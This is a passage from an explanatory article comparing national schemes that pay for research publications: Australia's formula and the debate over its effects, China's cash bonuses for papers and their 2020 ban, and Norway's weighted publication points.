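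Her best evidence came from researchers outside the universities. Hospitals, government agencies and the national research body, the Commonwealth Scientific and Industrial Research Organisation (CSIRO), published in the same journals and often worked with university staff. None of them received money by the formula, and none showed a turning point around 1989–93. Any cause that affected all Australian science, such as a change in the journals that ISI covered, should have affected their figures too. The comparison is imperfect because CSIRO was under growing pressure to find outside funding at the time, and without that pressure its publishing might have increased as well.

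The pattern also held in almost every field. In chemistry, the universities' share of the bottom quarter rose by 137 percent and their share of the top quarter by 24 percent, while their share of the second quarter fell by 17 percent. Growth was most even in the physical sciences, where their share rose by 42 percent in the top quarter and 85 percent in the bottom one.

For further comparison, Spain began paying salary bonuses in 1989 to scientists who published in prestigious journals, roughly the top third of each subject list, and Spanish output rose well above its long-term trend. This supports the idea that scientists publish more when paid to, but it cannot support the idea that they move to weaker journals, since Spain did not pay for those.

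Universities under the same formula responded very differently. Adelaide's share of papers rose by 23 percent in the top quarter of journals and by 206 percent in the bottom quarter. At Queensland the rises were 78 percent and 82 percent, and at James Cook University the top quarter grew fastest. In 15 of the 24 universities where growth had sped up, the bottom quarter grew fastest. The formula paid for papers regardless of quality, but researchers still had to impress grant panels, appointment committees and colleagues in their field. Butler points to such conflicting signals as a reason for the differences.

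### The problem of dates

The growth in papers fits the introduction of the formula fairly well, but the fall in citation impact came too early. Australia's rank for citation impact dropped from sixth to tenth between 1988 and 1993. Universities first submitted publication data in 1993, and the government did not pay for publications until 1995, so the payments cannot have caused the fall unless universities anticipated them.

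Universities may well have responded to the policy changes before they formally took effect, a point partly at issue in the 2017 debate over the Australian case. *The effect of the Indonesian higher education evaluation system on conference proceedings publications* (Purnell, 2019) summarises Butler's answer that universities knew of the changes and responded long beforehand. The payment rules make this plausible for 1993 and 1994. The government used publications from those two years to divide the money for 1996, so a university that published more in 1993 eventually earned more.

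The argument is much harder to extend back to 1988. Any weak papers that lowered the country's average by 1993 would have been written by about 1992, before universities had reported their publications. Lab Online's account of the earlier book gives another reason for doubt. It reports that citations rose in line with papers in the 1990s, but that Australia did not regain the ground it had lost in the second half of the 1980s. If citations and papers grew at the same rate, the average paper was cited no less after the payments began than just before.

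The 1988 reforms, which brought institutions that had done little research into the university system, may also have lowered the average, but by about 6 percent at most. The former institutes and colleges in Butler's figures produced only about 2,300 papers in 1988–92, compared with 37,721 for all universities, and the 6 percent estimate assumes that nobody cited those papers.

Butler blamed an "increased culture of evaluation", not the formula alone. Part of her evidence was a comparison of two universities that had adopted different research strategies in the late 1980s. Managers who began counting papers in 1988 could have caused an early decline, but that would be evidence about management by numbers in general, and the payment per paper would have played no part in the fall from sixth to tenth.

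The growth is hard to date precisely because the figures cover five-year windows, and the 1989–93 window already includes the first year of data collection. O'Neill reports that papers in the bottom quarter doubled between 1995 and 2000, which would place the change after the first payments. But Butler's own comparison runs from 1989–93 to 1996–2000, so some of the growth could have come earlier.

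### The 2017 reanalysis

Van den Besselaar, Heyman and Sandström (2017), in *Perverse effects of output-based research funding?*, repeated and extended the analysis with a longer data series. They concluded that after Australia introduced evaluation and performance-based funding, its share of world papers and the quality of its research both rose, so its total impact grew greatly. They also wrote that the decline was hard to find even in a reconstruction of Butler's data. They argued that if paying for output affected quality at all, the effect was positive.

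The later researchers had an advantage over Butler because their series was longer. Citations take years to accumulate, and Butler had examined the 1990s when they had barely ended. According to Purnell, they could also use the citations to each article, whereas a journal average gives only a rough idea of how often an individual paper is cited. Their finding that the average Australian paper became better cited is strong evidence against a lasting decline.

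The rise in Australia's citation impact is weaker evidence that the formula caused it. Van den Besselaar and colleagues had objected to Butler's causal claim, but a rise after a reform is no easier to attribute to the reform than a fall. For example, scientists everywhere were also collaborating more across borders, which could have raised Australia's citation impact under any funding system. In data on Russian regions, Gareev and Peker found that citations per paper were highly correlated with the share of papers with foreign co-authors.

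The two sides were also partly arguing about different quantities. Van den Besselaar and colleagues said Butler had found a lower total impact compared with other countries, but she reported a decline in average impact, measured as citations per paper relative to the world. A country can publish many more papers and collect more citations in total while its average falls, so evidence of greater total impact does not contradict her.

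The *Journal of Informetrics* published the reanalysis together with replies by Butler, by Aagaard and Schneider, and by Gläser, Hicks and Martin, followed by a rejoinder from van den Besselaar, Heyman and Sandström. Abramo and colleagues write that the dispute about Australia grew into a broader one about how to study such systems.

In her reply, Butler also rejected the assumption that a paper in a low-impact journal must be poor. She noted that Australians had published more in high-impact journals too, but that this output had grown more slowly than output in other journals. This position is narrower than her 2003 conclusion that productivity had risen and impact had declined. In *When social scientists disagree*, Martin (2017) compared Butler's conclusion with that of her critics and asked how researchers could disagree so completely about the same country. According to Gareev and Peker,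 he tried to reconcile the two and found that the critics had somewhat overstated Butler's claims.

*Science of science* (2022), a review of citation models and research evaluation, sets a demanding standard for a causal claim of this kind. A researcher has to account for other changes that happened at the same time and trace the policy from the national rule to individual scientists' decisions and back to the national figures. For Australia, the path from ministry to university and the national figures are well documented, but the scientists' decisions are much less so. Butler inferred them from the results, and a count of papers by journal can't show whether an author split a study, chose a less selective journal, or worked harder and had more to publish.

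### Output, journals and average quality

The debate involves three separate claims: that the formula raised output, that it moved output towards weaker journals, and that it lowered the average quality of Australian research.

There is good evidence that output rose. The growth occurred in universities but not in other research bodies, it occurred in nearly all fields, and new universities and extra staff explain only part of it. Both sides accept that policy contributed to the increase. Soo (2008), in *The effect of market-based policies on academic research performance*, found that universities across the sector improved between 1992 and 2004 and that the gap between them narrowed, although the effect of the reforms seemed to fade over time. Management practices aimed at individual schools and faculties had the most consistent effect, which fits the idea that the national incentive worked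 through local managers.

The formula arrived along with other pressures to perform, and nobody has cleanly separated their effects. Some of the growth may also have come from authors moving from unindexed to indexed journals, which would have raised Australia's share of the index without their writing anything more. This shift cannot explain all of the growth, because the government's own count covered both kinds of journal and still rose by 10 percent between the 2000 and 2002 allocations.

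The claim about weaker journals is also correct in that growth was fastest there, but Australian universities did not abandon good journals. Their share of the top quarter grew by 28 percent, almost twice as fast as their share of the second quarter, which a simple move to easier journals would not produce. The formula is a plausible cause of the growth in weaker journals, since it gave authors no reason to hold out for a better journal, and Norway's weighted system later raised output without a similar shift.

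The claim that the formula lowered average quality has fared worst. The fall in the rankings came too early, and the longer data point upwards. Yet a move towards weaker journals is quite compatible with a rising average. Suppose that a country starts with 1,000 papers and that each group of journals then grows at the Australian rate, with the number of citations per paper unchanged within each group:

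| Journals | Papers before | Papers after | Citations per paper |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top quarter | 400 | 512 | 8 |
| Second quarter | 300 | 345 | 4 |
| Third quarter | 200 | 310 | 2 |
| Bottom quarter | 100 | 200 | 1 |

The numbers of papers and citations per paper are invented, and only the growth rates come from the real case. Total citations rise 28 percent, from 4,900 to 6,296, but the average falls 6 percent, from 4.90 to 4.61 citations per paper, because the weaker groups grow faster. If papers in every group also attracted 10 percent more citations than before, the average would rise to 5.07 despite the shift, so Butler's claim about the journals and her critics' claim about the average could both be correct.

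Gareev and Peker found a similar pattern in data on Russian regions from 2009 to 2021. Regions with more papers per researcher tended to have a higher citation impact for their fields, but a smaller share of papers in the top quarter of journals. These correlations come from another country and a later period, so they are not evidence of the cause in Australia. They do show that higher output can be associated with either higher or lower quality, depending on whether quality is measured by citations or journal standing.

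Some Australians saw the figures as good news from the start, because the universities had also gained ground in the best journals. Butler answered that the government had introduced the formula to reward quality, which a count of publications does not measure. Her objection is sound even if the average never fell, because a university that doubled its output of routine papers took money from one that produced a few excellent ones.

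### Why the payment lasted

The government nearly ended the payment after four years. In June 1999 the education minister, David Kemp, issued a discussion paper proposing to drop publications from the formula, on the ground that paying for them had probably increased volume at the expense of quality. The paper also cited unreliable data and the cost of collecting it.

The Australian Vice-Chancellors' Committee, which represented all 36 universities in the scheme, objected to the plan. It argued that publications were the only quality measure that met every requirement for dividing money across the whole sector. More than half of the universities earned a larger share from publications than the notional 10 percent, so most of the committee's members stood to lose. The government dropped the plan from its final policy statement. Two years later, the government was distributing nearly three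 times as much money by formula, and the amount a university received for each paper had tripled.

When a further review in 2002 examined whether the formula should include quality measures, most universities still wanted to keep the collection of publications. Few knew of any measures beyond the journal impact factor and simple citation counts. According to O'Neill, Butler herself warned that hastily removing publications could cause as many problems as it solved.

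Abramo and colleagues blame the choice of measure. They argue that if funding had depended on the total impact of a university's papers, nobody would have had a reason to produce papers of low value. Such funding would have removed the reward for uncited papers but created one for extra citations, which researchers can also produce by citing themselves and one another.

### Excellence in Research for Australia

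Australia's next response, Excellence in Research for Australia (ERA), was closer to the British model. The Australian Research Council ran the first full round in 2010. Expert committees rated each university's research field by field, using citation data in the sciences and peer review in most other subjects.

For that first round the council also ranked journals in four tiers, from A* down to C. The ranks seemed to correct the old formula's central fault, which was that it did not distinguish strong journals from weak ones. *An evaluation of the Australian Research Council's journal ranking* (2010) cites earlier work that questioned whether the draft ranks favoured some fields over others. University managers soon began to set their staff targets for papers in A* and A journals. In 2011 the science minister, Kim Carr, dropped the ranks and gave those targets as an example of their misuse.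 British business schools had used a journal list in much the same way. In both countries, managers used a rough guide for judging research to tell staff where to publish.

The government kept paying universities per paper for several years alongside ERA. It removed publications from the block grant formulas in 2017, after 22 years, and has since based the formulas on research income and completed research degrees.

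ERA ended because of its workload. In August 2022 the education minister, Jason Clare, stopped preparations for the 2023 round and asked for "a modern, data-driven approach informed by expert review" (Research Professional News, *Jason Clare launches Australian Research Council review*). He wanted the new process ready for 2024–25. The commentator Ksenia Sawczak writes that universities applauded the cancellation of a cumbersome and outdated exercise, but she questions whether a lighter version would be worth having.

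That deadline passed without one. In July 2025 the council opened a consultation on a replacement, the Research Insights Capability, which would use interactive data displays, detailed reports and an annual account of the state of Australian research. Library Learning Space (2025) reported that the council promised not to rank, score or rate institutions. In *IRU Feedback on “A new approach to research evaluation”* (2025), Innovative Research Universities, a group of universities, supported a larger role for the council in analysing and linking national data. The consultation closed in November after more than 50 sessions and more than 30 written submissions. The design described in the Australian Research Council's *The ARC's Research Insights Capability* is still unfinished.

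A promise not to score institutions removes the most obvious target for gaming. But universities could still build their own league tables from the published data, and some probably will if Hicks is right that prestige matters more than money.

Funding may change as well. In March 2026, the Australian Government published *Ambitious Australia*, the final report of a year-long independent review of research and development. According to Times Higher Education's *All-or-nothing R&D reforms ‘will prevent Australia’s stagnation’*, the review recommended relaxing the research requirements on universities, putting more money into competitive grants and finding a reliable way to estimate the full cost of research.

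## China from 1990: cash bonuses for papers and the 2020 ban

Chinese universities paid cash bonuses for papers directly to authors, whereas in Australia the money went to the university. The bonus for a paper in *Nature* could be several times a professor's annual salary.

### From one department to most universities

The physics department of Nanjing University paid about US$25 for each paper indexed in Web of Science around 1990, and between $60 and $120 by the mid-1990s. Chinese researchers call these "SCI papers", after the Science Citation Index. Nanjing was the first Chinese university to use SCI papers to evaluate research, and in the 1990s it published more of them than any other Chinese university for seven years in a row. Quan, Chen and Shu (2017) report in *Publish or impoverish* that other universities then copied Nanjing's evaluation rules and bonuses.

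No ministry ordered universities to pay the bonuses, but national funding gave them a reason to. *China's Research Evaluation Reform* (Shu, Liu and Larivière, 2022) explains that three national programmes, Project 211, Project 985 and Double First-Class, gave large sums to a small group of universities, and that the number of international publications was a key condition for admission. Universities therefore also required SCI papers for doctoral degrees, hiring and promotion. Because careers and bonuses depended on the same papers, it is hard to isolate the effect of the cash. Many researchers welcomed evaluation by paper counts because they thought personal connections and seniority biased Chinese peer review.

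Quan and colleagues write that every Chinese university and research institution eventually had a bonus policy. But in a survey reported in *China's science, technology, engineering, and mathematics (STEM) research environment*, 550 of 731 respondents (75 percent) said that their department or university rewarded papers in English-language foreign journals. The usual payment was 500 to 5,000 yuan (roughly $75 to $750), far below the sums that made headlines.

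### How Quan and colleagues found the policies

Universities kept their bonus rules in internal documents, and some kept them confidential so that rivals could not outbid them. Quan and colleagues divided China's 1,236 universities with undergraduate programmes into 21 groups, one for each combination of seven regions and three tiers. The top tier contained the 39 universities in Project 985, the second the other 73 in Project 211, and the third the remaining 1,124. The researchers then used the search engine Baidu to look for bonus policies in each group, and staff at some universities gave them documents privately.

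The study covered 168 policies, issued between 1999 and 2016, from 25 universities in the top tier, 33 in the second and 42 in the third. The sample wasn't random, because the researchers could use only the policies they found. The universities sampled from the top two tiers resembled those tiers as a whole in staff, papers, funding and graduate students. Those from the third tier were less typical, averaging 290 international papers in 2014 against 136 for the whole tier. The study excluded the humanities and social sciences, where universities used different rules.

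### What each payment rule rewarded

Quan and colleagues found four payment rules, and some universities combined several of them. The simplest, used in 31 policies, paid a flat rate for every indexed paper. Like the Australian formula, it gave authors an incentive to publish more papers in easier journals.

Another 49 policies tied the payment to the journal impact factor. Nautilus' *Fame is Fortune in Sino-science* (2013) gives a formula that some institutions used:

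$$\text{bonus} = 10{,}000 \text{ yuan} \times (1 + f)$$

Here $f$ is the journal's impact factor. A paper in a journal with an impact factor of 3 earns 40,000 yuan. If the author splits the study into three papers for journals with an impact factor of 1, each earns 20,000 yuan and the total is 60,000. In general, splitting one paper into $k$ papers for journals with impact factor $g$ pays better whenever

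$$k(1 + g) > 1 + f$$

In the example, the single paper would earn more than the three smaller ones only if it appeared in a journal with an impact factor above 5. The formula therefore rewards publication in the most prestigious journals, but in ordinary journals it still rewards salami slicing, the practice of splitting one study into several papers.

The most common rule, in 99 policies, used journal quartiles, which rank journals by impact factor within each discipline. Most universities relied on a version by the Chinese Academy of Sciences, in which the top group held the best 5 percent of journals, the next two held 15 and 30 percent, and the last held the bottom half. PLOS ONE, a large multidisciplinary journal, had a higher impact factor than JASIST, a leading journal in information science (3.5 against 2.8), but the Academy put PLOS ONE in the third group and JASIST in the first.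 In 2016 universities paid an average of $984 for a paper in PLOS ONE and $2,488 for one in JASIST. The quartile rule thus reduced the advantage of heavily cited fields, but authors gained much more by finding a journal just above a group boundary than by aiming higher within a group.

Only 15 policies paid according to how often the paper itself was cited, over a fixed period such as three or five years or without a time limit. All but one came from universities in the top two tiers. These were the only policies that based payment on the article instead of its journal, and the only ones under which self-citation could directly earn money.

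Flat rates and journal impact factors were the popular ways to set bonuses in the late 1990s and early 2000s. Journal quartiles became more common from 2005 and dominant from 2013.

### What a paper was worth

Payments for a single paper ranged from $30 to $165,000, and some universities announced that the price of a paper in *Nature* or *Science* was negotiable. Quan and colleagues applied the policies to a set of well-known journals to find the average payment to a first author:

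| Journal | All tiers, 2008 | All tiers, 2016 | Top tier, 2016 | Third tier, 2016 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Nature* or *Science* | $26,212 | $43,783 | $38,846 | $63,187 |
| PNAS | $3,156 | $3,513 | $2,704 | $5,488 |
| JASIST | $1,737 | $2,488 | $1,465 | $3,902 |
| PLOS ONE | $1,096 | $984 | $401 | $1,661 |
| LIBRI (a low-ranked library science journal) | $650 | $484 | $216 | $642 |

Universities that already had plenty of indexed papers began to pay more for papers in prestigious journals. At 40 universities that already had a bonus policy by 2008, average payments for *Nature* and *Science* rose by 67 percent in eight years, while those for the weakest journal fell by a quarter. The change was sharper at Zhejiang University, which between 2002 and 2015 raised its bonus for *Nature* or *Science* from $6,000 to $45,000 and cut its payment for a JASIST or LIBRI paper from $525 to nothing.

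Third-tier universities paid more for a paper in every journal in the table, although the average budget in the upper two tiers was about 12 times as large. Quan and colleagues think the third-tier universities needed the papers more. A paper in *Nature* earned as much as 97 papers in *PLOS ONE* at a top-tier university, but only as much as 38 at a third-tier one. Routine papers therefore paid better, relative to *Nature* papers, at the universities where researchers had the least chance of getting into *Nature*.

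Quan and colleagues compare these sums with average annual salaries of about $8,600 for professors and $3,100 for newly hired ones. The largest bonus equaled 19 years of an average professor's salary, and the bonus for a JASIST paper equaled about ten months of a new professor's salary. The ratios are rough because only the salaries are adjusted for purchasing power.

### Paying the first author

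In 118 of the 168 policies, only the first author could claim the bonus, and 22 of these also required that person to be the corresponding author, who deals with the journal. Another 25 made an exception to this first-author rule for papers in especially prestigious journals. Only 13 paid later authors for any eligible paper, typically half the bonus to the second author and a quarter to the third.

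A first-author rule removes the reward for adding names, because the university pays once however many people sign. But it gives colleagues a new reason to split their work. If three people write one paper on a joint project, only the first author earns a bonus, whereas all three can earn one by writing three papers and taking turns as first author. The rule also discourages people from joining projects that somebody else will lead. Quan and colleagues did not measure either effect, though both follow from the payment rules.

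An editorial, *We need to talk about authorship*, suggests that such rules probably contributed to the growth of joint first authorship, where several people share first place. *PreprintMatch* (2022) compared preprints, which are posted before peer review, with their published versions. It found that researchers in China added more authors before publication than researchers in equally productive countries did. The study suggests that cash bonuses may be the reason, because preprints didn't earn them. But most policies paid an added author only if that person was listed first, so promotion rules or favours to colleagues may explain more of the difference.

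### The Heilongjiang crystallographer and the risk of fraud

Between 2004 and 2009, over half of the bonus money at Heilongjiang University went to one professor, who published 279 papers in *Acta Crystallographica Section E*. The professor's laboratory looked for new crystal structures and published about one paper a week on them. Quan and colleagues present this as a case of the bonus replacing the purpose of the research, because a long project would have earned less.

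They don't suggest that the structures were false, so whether the professor gamed the system depends on what the university wanted to pay for. It got indexed papers, but if it wanted important discoveries in chemistry, it spent half its money on repeating one routine task.

A bonus also rewards a fabricated paper as much as a real one, and some Chinese researchers have bought finished papers from commercial sellers. *Testing Hypotheses on Risk Factors for Scientific Misconduct* compared papers containing duplicated images with matched papers without them. For the kinds of duplication most likely to be deliberate, the risk was higher in countries that paid cash for publications. The study cautions that this does not prove cause, since those countries may differ in other ways, such as how they police misconduct. A follow-up, *Do individual and institutional predictors of misconduct vary by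 country*, matched papers by the first author's country to remove such differences and found that the risk factors varied between countries, possibly because of their incentive policies. An earlier study, *Misconduct Policies, Academic Culture and Career Stage*, also suggested that cash might harm integrity, but found no sign that other performance incentives raised the risk.

Retraction figures are weaker evidence against the bonuses. Shu and colleagues report that since 2004, China's share of the world's retracted papers has exceeded its share of all papers. In 2020 China accounted for 490 of 2,061 retractions, or 24 percent, but it also published almost a quarter of the world's papers, so the excess that year was small.

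### Whether the bonuses raised output

Quan and colleagues conclude that the bonuses led to a "radical increase" in China's international papers, but they state that they did not test whether bonuses and the number of papers were correlated. They cite several Chinese case studies which found that bonuses could increase researchers' motivation and output. Nanjing's early lead is consistent with those findings, although $25 was a small payment and the university had also begun to judge its staff by the same papers. Franzoni, Scellato and Stephan found no significant link across countries between cash bonuses and publications in *Science*, according to The Scholarly Kitchen's *Are Cash Bonuses the Right Incentive for Science Authors* (2011).

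The national totals can't show whether the bonuses increased the number of papers, because research spending grew even faster than publication. Between 1995 and 2013, China's spending on research and development rose 34-fold, from $5.23 billion to $177.70 billion, while its papers in Web of Science rose almost 18-fold, from 13,134 to 232,070. The comparison is loose because the spending includes research by companies, but China would surely have published far more papers in 2013 than in 1995 even without bonuses.

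Chinese companies provide better causal evidence, though it concerns patents. Wu and Luo (2025), in *Does pay-for-performance distort researchers’ innovation behavior*, used a policy change to study performance pay in listed firms. Performance pay led to fewer inventions and more utility models, which protect smaller technical improvements. Researchers earned more by producing more of this lower-quality output. University scientists may respond differently, but the result supports the idea that paying researchers for each output shifts their effort towards easier work.

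### The documents of February 2020

The government had already tried to reduce the weight of SCI papers. President Xi Jinping called for changes in 2016, and in 2018 three ministries and two national academies asked universities to stop judging researchers only by papers, titles, degrees and awards. Shu and colleagues saw no significant change afterwards.

The pandemic gave the government a stronger reason to act. Chinese scientists had published findings in the *New England Journal of Medicine* on human-to-human transmission of the coronavirus, and local health workers learned of them from that article. Many people in China were angry that the scientists had put publishing in an international journal ahead of informing their own country.

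On 17 February 2020, China's Ministry of Science and Technology issued trial measures against judging research by "papers only" (*关于破除科技评价中“唯论文”不良导向的若干措施（试行）*). A day later, it and the Ministry of Education issued a guideline for universities on the use of SCI paper metrics (*关于规范高等学校 SCI 论文相关指标使用树立正确评价导向的若干意见*).

The science ministry forbade universities and institutes to link bonuses to the number of papers or the impact factor. It also banned the use of national project funds to reward papers, and said it would take back any such reward along with the project's unspent money. A university that kept paying could lose national funding for its publication costs until it complied. The joint guideline told universities to cancel rewards based "directly" on SCI indicators and to stop making those indicators a condition for hiring. The ministries used weaker language about publication quotas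 for staff and students, calling them inappropriate.

For basic research, evaluators now had to judge a few "representative works" chosen by the applicant. The limit was five for an individual or project, ten for a team, 20 for a national laboratory and 40 for a central research institute. In principle, at least a third of these works, or two out of five, had to be in domestic journals. The ministry applied this minimum only to the representative works, although Shu and colleagues describe it as covering all of a researcher's papers. For applied research, papers were no longer to be the main criterion.

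A limit of five papers removes much of the reward for salami slicing, since a sixth paper adds nothing to the application. The journal's name could still matter, because the science ministry encouraged papers in top international journals, selected Chinese journals and leading conferences, and let each institution draw up its own list. A reader of The Scholarly Kitchen's *New Chinese Policy Could Reshape Global STM Publishing* (2020) objected that such lists were mostly based on the impact factor.

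Researchers welcomed the ban but worried that it could make China less competitive in science, according to Nature Index's *China bans cash rewards for publishing papers* (2020). The education ministry stressed that it was not rejecting the SCI or publishing itself, according to China Daily's *China moves to change paper-reliant academic evaluation system in universities*. In December, the ministry extended the campaign to the humanities and social sciences with its *关于破除高校哲学社会科学研究评价中“唯论文”不良导向的若干意见* (2020).

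In *The New Research Assessment Reform in China and Its Implementation*, Zhang and Sivertsen (2020) supported the reform's aims but doubted that universities could carry it out alone within a few months. They recommended a national list of journals and a shared database of research. They also warned that peer review entirely within one institution could suffer from cronyism, which might especially worry young researchers used to being judged by international reviewers.

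### Bonuses under other names

Some rules changed quickly. *The End of Publish or Perish* (Max Planck Institute for the History of Science, 2020) reports that applicants to the National Natural Science Foundation of China could now list only five papers, without citation scores. In July 2020 the foundation and the science ministry banned the use of national grants to encourage paper production.

All 31 provinces responded within a year, but 15 only forwarded the two documents. The other 16 issued their own, but none of these offered an alternative to SCI indicators. The education ministry kept promoting the Double First-Class program, which still used Web of Science indicators to select universities.

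Shu and colleagues also report that some universities replaced the cash with points for each SCI paper, which staff could convert into salary at the end of the year. Read narrowly, the joint guideline allowed this, because it banned only rewards based directly on the indicators. They cite a 2017 work for the points system, so it may be older than the ban, and they don't estimate how many universities used it. Times Higher Education's *China’s promised research reform ‘little more than PR exercise’* quotes a passage in which they compared the reform to "a communication exercise to appease public anger".

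Openly paid bonuses also survived the 2020 ban. Zou (2024), in *1m yuan rewards for papers in top journal spark debate*, describes awards of 1 million yuan ($138,000) each to research teams at Nanjing University of Chinese Medicine and Guizhou University of Traditional Chinese Medicine. Each team had published a paper in *Nature*, one the first from its university and the other the first from its province. The president of the Guizhou university said the award recognised outstanding results and a contribution to medicine, and did not mention impact factors. Chu Zhaohui of the Chinese Academy of Educational Sciences gave a more practical reason, that papers in top journals help a university attract students and government money. As long as that is true, universities have much the same reason to pay bonuses as they had before 2020.

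### Warning lists, fees and retractions

The science ministry also ordered regular warning lists of Chinese and foreign journals, and a blacklist for those with poor management, a bad academic reputation or an overriding interest in profit. Researchers may not use national project money to publish in a listed journal. They need approval from a committee at their institution for any paper that costs more than 20,000 yuan (about $2,850) to publish.

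Many journals stood to lose income under these rules. Shu and colleagues estimate that Chinese institutions incurred about $165 million in fees for 89,165 open-access papers in 2018. Between 58,769 and 83,961 of those papers would not have qualified for reimbursement as high-quality papers, depending on which journal ranking a university used. They thought that open-access publishing worldwide might shrink by 14 to 20 percent as a result. This estimate assumes that authors would not find other money, but the ministry's rule covers only funds from national science programmes.

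Unreliable papers have remained a problem since the ban. *High prevalence of articles with image-related problems in animal studies* cites a report that about 8,200 of 9,600 retracted articles from the publisher Hindawi had at least one co-author in China. It also cites a survey, published in 2024, of trainee doctors at 17 hospitals in southwest China, in which 53.7 percent admitted to some form of research misconduct. Neither figure can show whether the ban had an effect, because neither has a comparison from before 2020. But they suggest that ending the official bonuses wasn't enough, and the article points to the pressures of Double First-Class as a possible reason.

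### Output after the ban

In 2020 The Scholarly Kitchen predicted that submissions from China to English-language journals would fall significantly, mostly at the weaker ones. Chinese researchers instead published a record 590,649 papers in Web of Science that year. It was too early to judge the reform by that total, since researchers had started much of the work before February.

According to *The Securitization of Science* (2026), China's output in Scopus more than doubled, from about 604,000 publications in 2018 to 1.31 million in 2025. Publications without foreign co-authors grew from roughly 464,000 to 1.08 million, and their citation impact rose from 0.85 to about 1.01, just above the world average. The ministries wanted this rise in quality, but it may have had causes other than their reforms, including the growth of Chinese research itself. Citations from other Chinese papers also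 count towards the measure.

If the bonuses had been the main reason for China's scientific growth, the 2020 ban should have slowed it, at least for a time. Growth continued, so Chinese science probably did not need official cash bonuses to keep expanding, although the evidence is weak because some universities kept paying them and careers still depended on papers.

### The case for the bonuses

The best argument for the bonuses applies to the whole SCI system, of which they were one part. Zhang and Sivertsen credit the system with helping China overtake the United States in number of papers, and write that advice from international reviewers helped Chinese researchers improve their work. Personal connections could sway a local committee, so acceptance by a foreign journal at least provided an outside judgement. But promotion rules could have led researchers to submit to the same journals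 without cash bonuses.

Tian Wentao, a doctoral student in Hunan, defended the 2024 awards on narrower grounds, telling *China Daily* that researchers earn too little for difficult, pioneering work and that large bonuses encourage them to attempt it. This is a reasonable defence of paying for a rare discovery, but it doesn't justify the flat rates of the 1990s and 2000s.

Some of the growth in international papers may also have come from researchers switching from domestic to international journals. The number of papers in China's main index of domestic journals began to fall in 2010, and by 2019 Chinese researchers published more papers internationally than at home. In a few fields, including crystallography, they stopped publishing in Chinese journals altogether. The bonuses probably sped up this shift, because in the natural sciences a paper in a Chinese journal outside Web of Science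 normally earned its author nothing.

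## The Nordic countries from 2004: weighted publication points designed to resist gaming

Norway began paying its universities for publications about a decade after Australia did, and the designers of the Norwegian scheme knew the Australian evidence. Schneider explains in *Publications or Citations* that they wanted more research and more international publishing, but without the increase in articles in weak journals that Butler had found in Australia. They still paid universities per publication, but changed how much each publication earned.

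### How a publication earned points

Norway introduced performance-based funding in 2002. At first the research part depended on doctoral degrees, outside income and the number of tenured researchers, but neither the ministry nor the universities liked the last measure. *The Norwegian Model in Norway* (Sivertsen, 2018) describes how the two sides designed publication points to replace it, with Sivertsen as expert adviser. The Norwegian Association of Higher Education Institutions published the design in 2004, and the ministry first used the points to divide money in 2006.

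A publication earned points only if it reported original research and came from an approved journal, series or book publisher. Approval required independent peer review and authors from several institutions. This rule kept universities from raising their counts by printing their own series, one of the easiest methods.

The approved outlets fell into two levels. Level 2 held the most selective international ones, and a journal article there earned three times as much as one at level 1:

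| Type of publication | Level 1 | Level 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Article in a journal or series | 1 | 3 |
| Chapter in a book | 0.7 | 1 |
| Book | 5 | 8 |

The designers added the higher rate to give authors a reason to aim for demanding journals, which the Australian formula had not done. Experts in each field propose the outlets for level 2, and a national publishing board makes the final decision. Together these outlets may produce no more than about a fifth of the field's publications worldwide. Without such a limit, every field would have a reason to promote the journals in which its own members published. Cristin's *Calculation of points for academic publications*, a guide from the national research database, explains that the limit applies to the number of publications, not the number of journals. Promoting one very large journal can therefore leave no room for several small ones.

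Web of Science and Scopus cover the humanities and social sciences poorly, so Norwegian institutions recorded all their scholarly publications in a shared national database. A historian could earn points for a book in Norwegian and so had less reason to switch to articles in English. Institutions could also inspect one another's entries, which made false claims easier to catch.

Institutions divided the points for a joint publication according to their numbers of authors, which removed the gain from adding one another's staff.

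As in Australia, a point lost value when everyone published more. Publications from 2013 affected the budget for 2015, according to the University of South-Eastern Norway's guide *Publication points and the Norwegian funding model*. By 2018 a point was worth less than €3,000.

The weights still rewarded salami slicing. An author who split one level-2 article into three level-1 articles earned the same 3 points, and one who split it into four earned 4. Splitting an article in two without changing level doubled the points. A level-1 book earned 5 points, while eight level-1 chapters earned 5.6 and six level-1 journal articles earned 6. The weights discouraged moving down a level, but only editors, referees and authors' own standards could prevent thinner papers at the same level.

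### The 2014 evaluation

In 2013 the universities' association asked a team from Aarhus University in Denmark whether the points had led to more and better research. Aagaard and colleagues found that total points rose by 82 percent between 2004 and 2012, while Norwegian papers in Web of Science rose by 69 percent. Research budgets were also growing fast, and the rise in Web of Science papers had begun before the indicator was introduced. But points grew much faster than resources, and the team concluded that the indicator had probably helped increase output.

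Much of the growth seemed to come from people and institutions that had published little before. The number of researchers with at least one publication in a given year almost tripled, although research staff grew by only about 21 percent from 2005. The large universities' share of the points fell. The near-tripling is hard to reconcile with the other figures, though. Average points per publishing researcher fell by only 9 percent, so total points should have more than doubled, but they rose by only 82 percent. Some of the new authors may have been people the early database had failed to record.

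Output kept growing steadily even though the value of each point fell considerably. This fits Hicks's view that prestige matters more than money, but output might also have risen for reasons that had little to do with the indicator.

The evaluation found little change in quality. Norway's citation impact stayed stable, at a fairly low level by international standards. Among researchers who published, the average number of level-1 publications rose by 20 percent and that of level-2 publications by 10 percent. If level 2 had started with a fifth of publications, its share would have fallen to between 18 and 19 percent. Sivertsen reports that the level-2 share then rose between 2011 and 2017.

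The evaluation by Aagaard and colleagues found no sign of salami slicing in the national figures. They accept that individual cases exist, but too few to affect the totals. Sivertsen adds that publications did not become shorter. The evaluation also found a moderate shift away from Norwegian in the humanities and social sciences, whereas Sivertsen writes that the balance between languages stayed the same. The outside evaluation deserves more weight on this point because Sivertsen helped to design the system.

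A comparison of Norway with Flanders, the Dutch-speaking part of Belgium, gives better evidence that the national database mattered. Sivertsen cites a study that found the use of English in the humanities and social sciences changed almost identically in both places between 2005 and 2009. But the share of publications in Web of Science rose rapidly in Flanders and stayed stable in Norway, probably because the two funding formulas counted different publications. Norwegian researchers could earn points for work outside the commercial databases, so they had less reason to move into them.

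Aagaard, Bloch and Schneider presented the main results to an international readership in *Impacts of performance-based research funding systems* (2015). The evaluators told the association that the indicator had probably stimulated more research but not better research, at least as measured by citations. They also questioned whether better research had ever been the aim, since the designers had introduced the two levels mainly to prevent harm.

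### The comparison with Australia

Schneider, Aagaard and Bloch (2016), in *What happens when national research funding is linked to differentiated publication counts*, compared Norway's results with Australia's. Output rose in both countries. Norway's citation impact held steady, and they found no sign that authors there had deliberately moved into the lowest-impact journals. They concluded that a weighted publication count had worked differently from an unweighted one.

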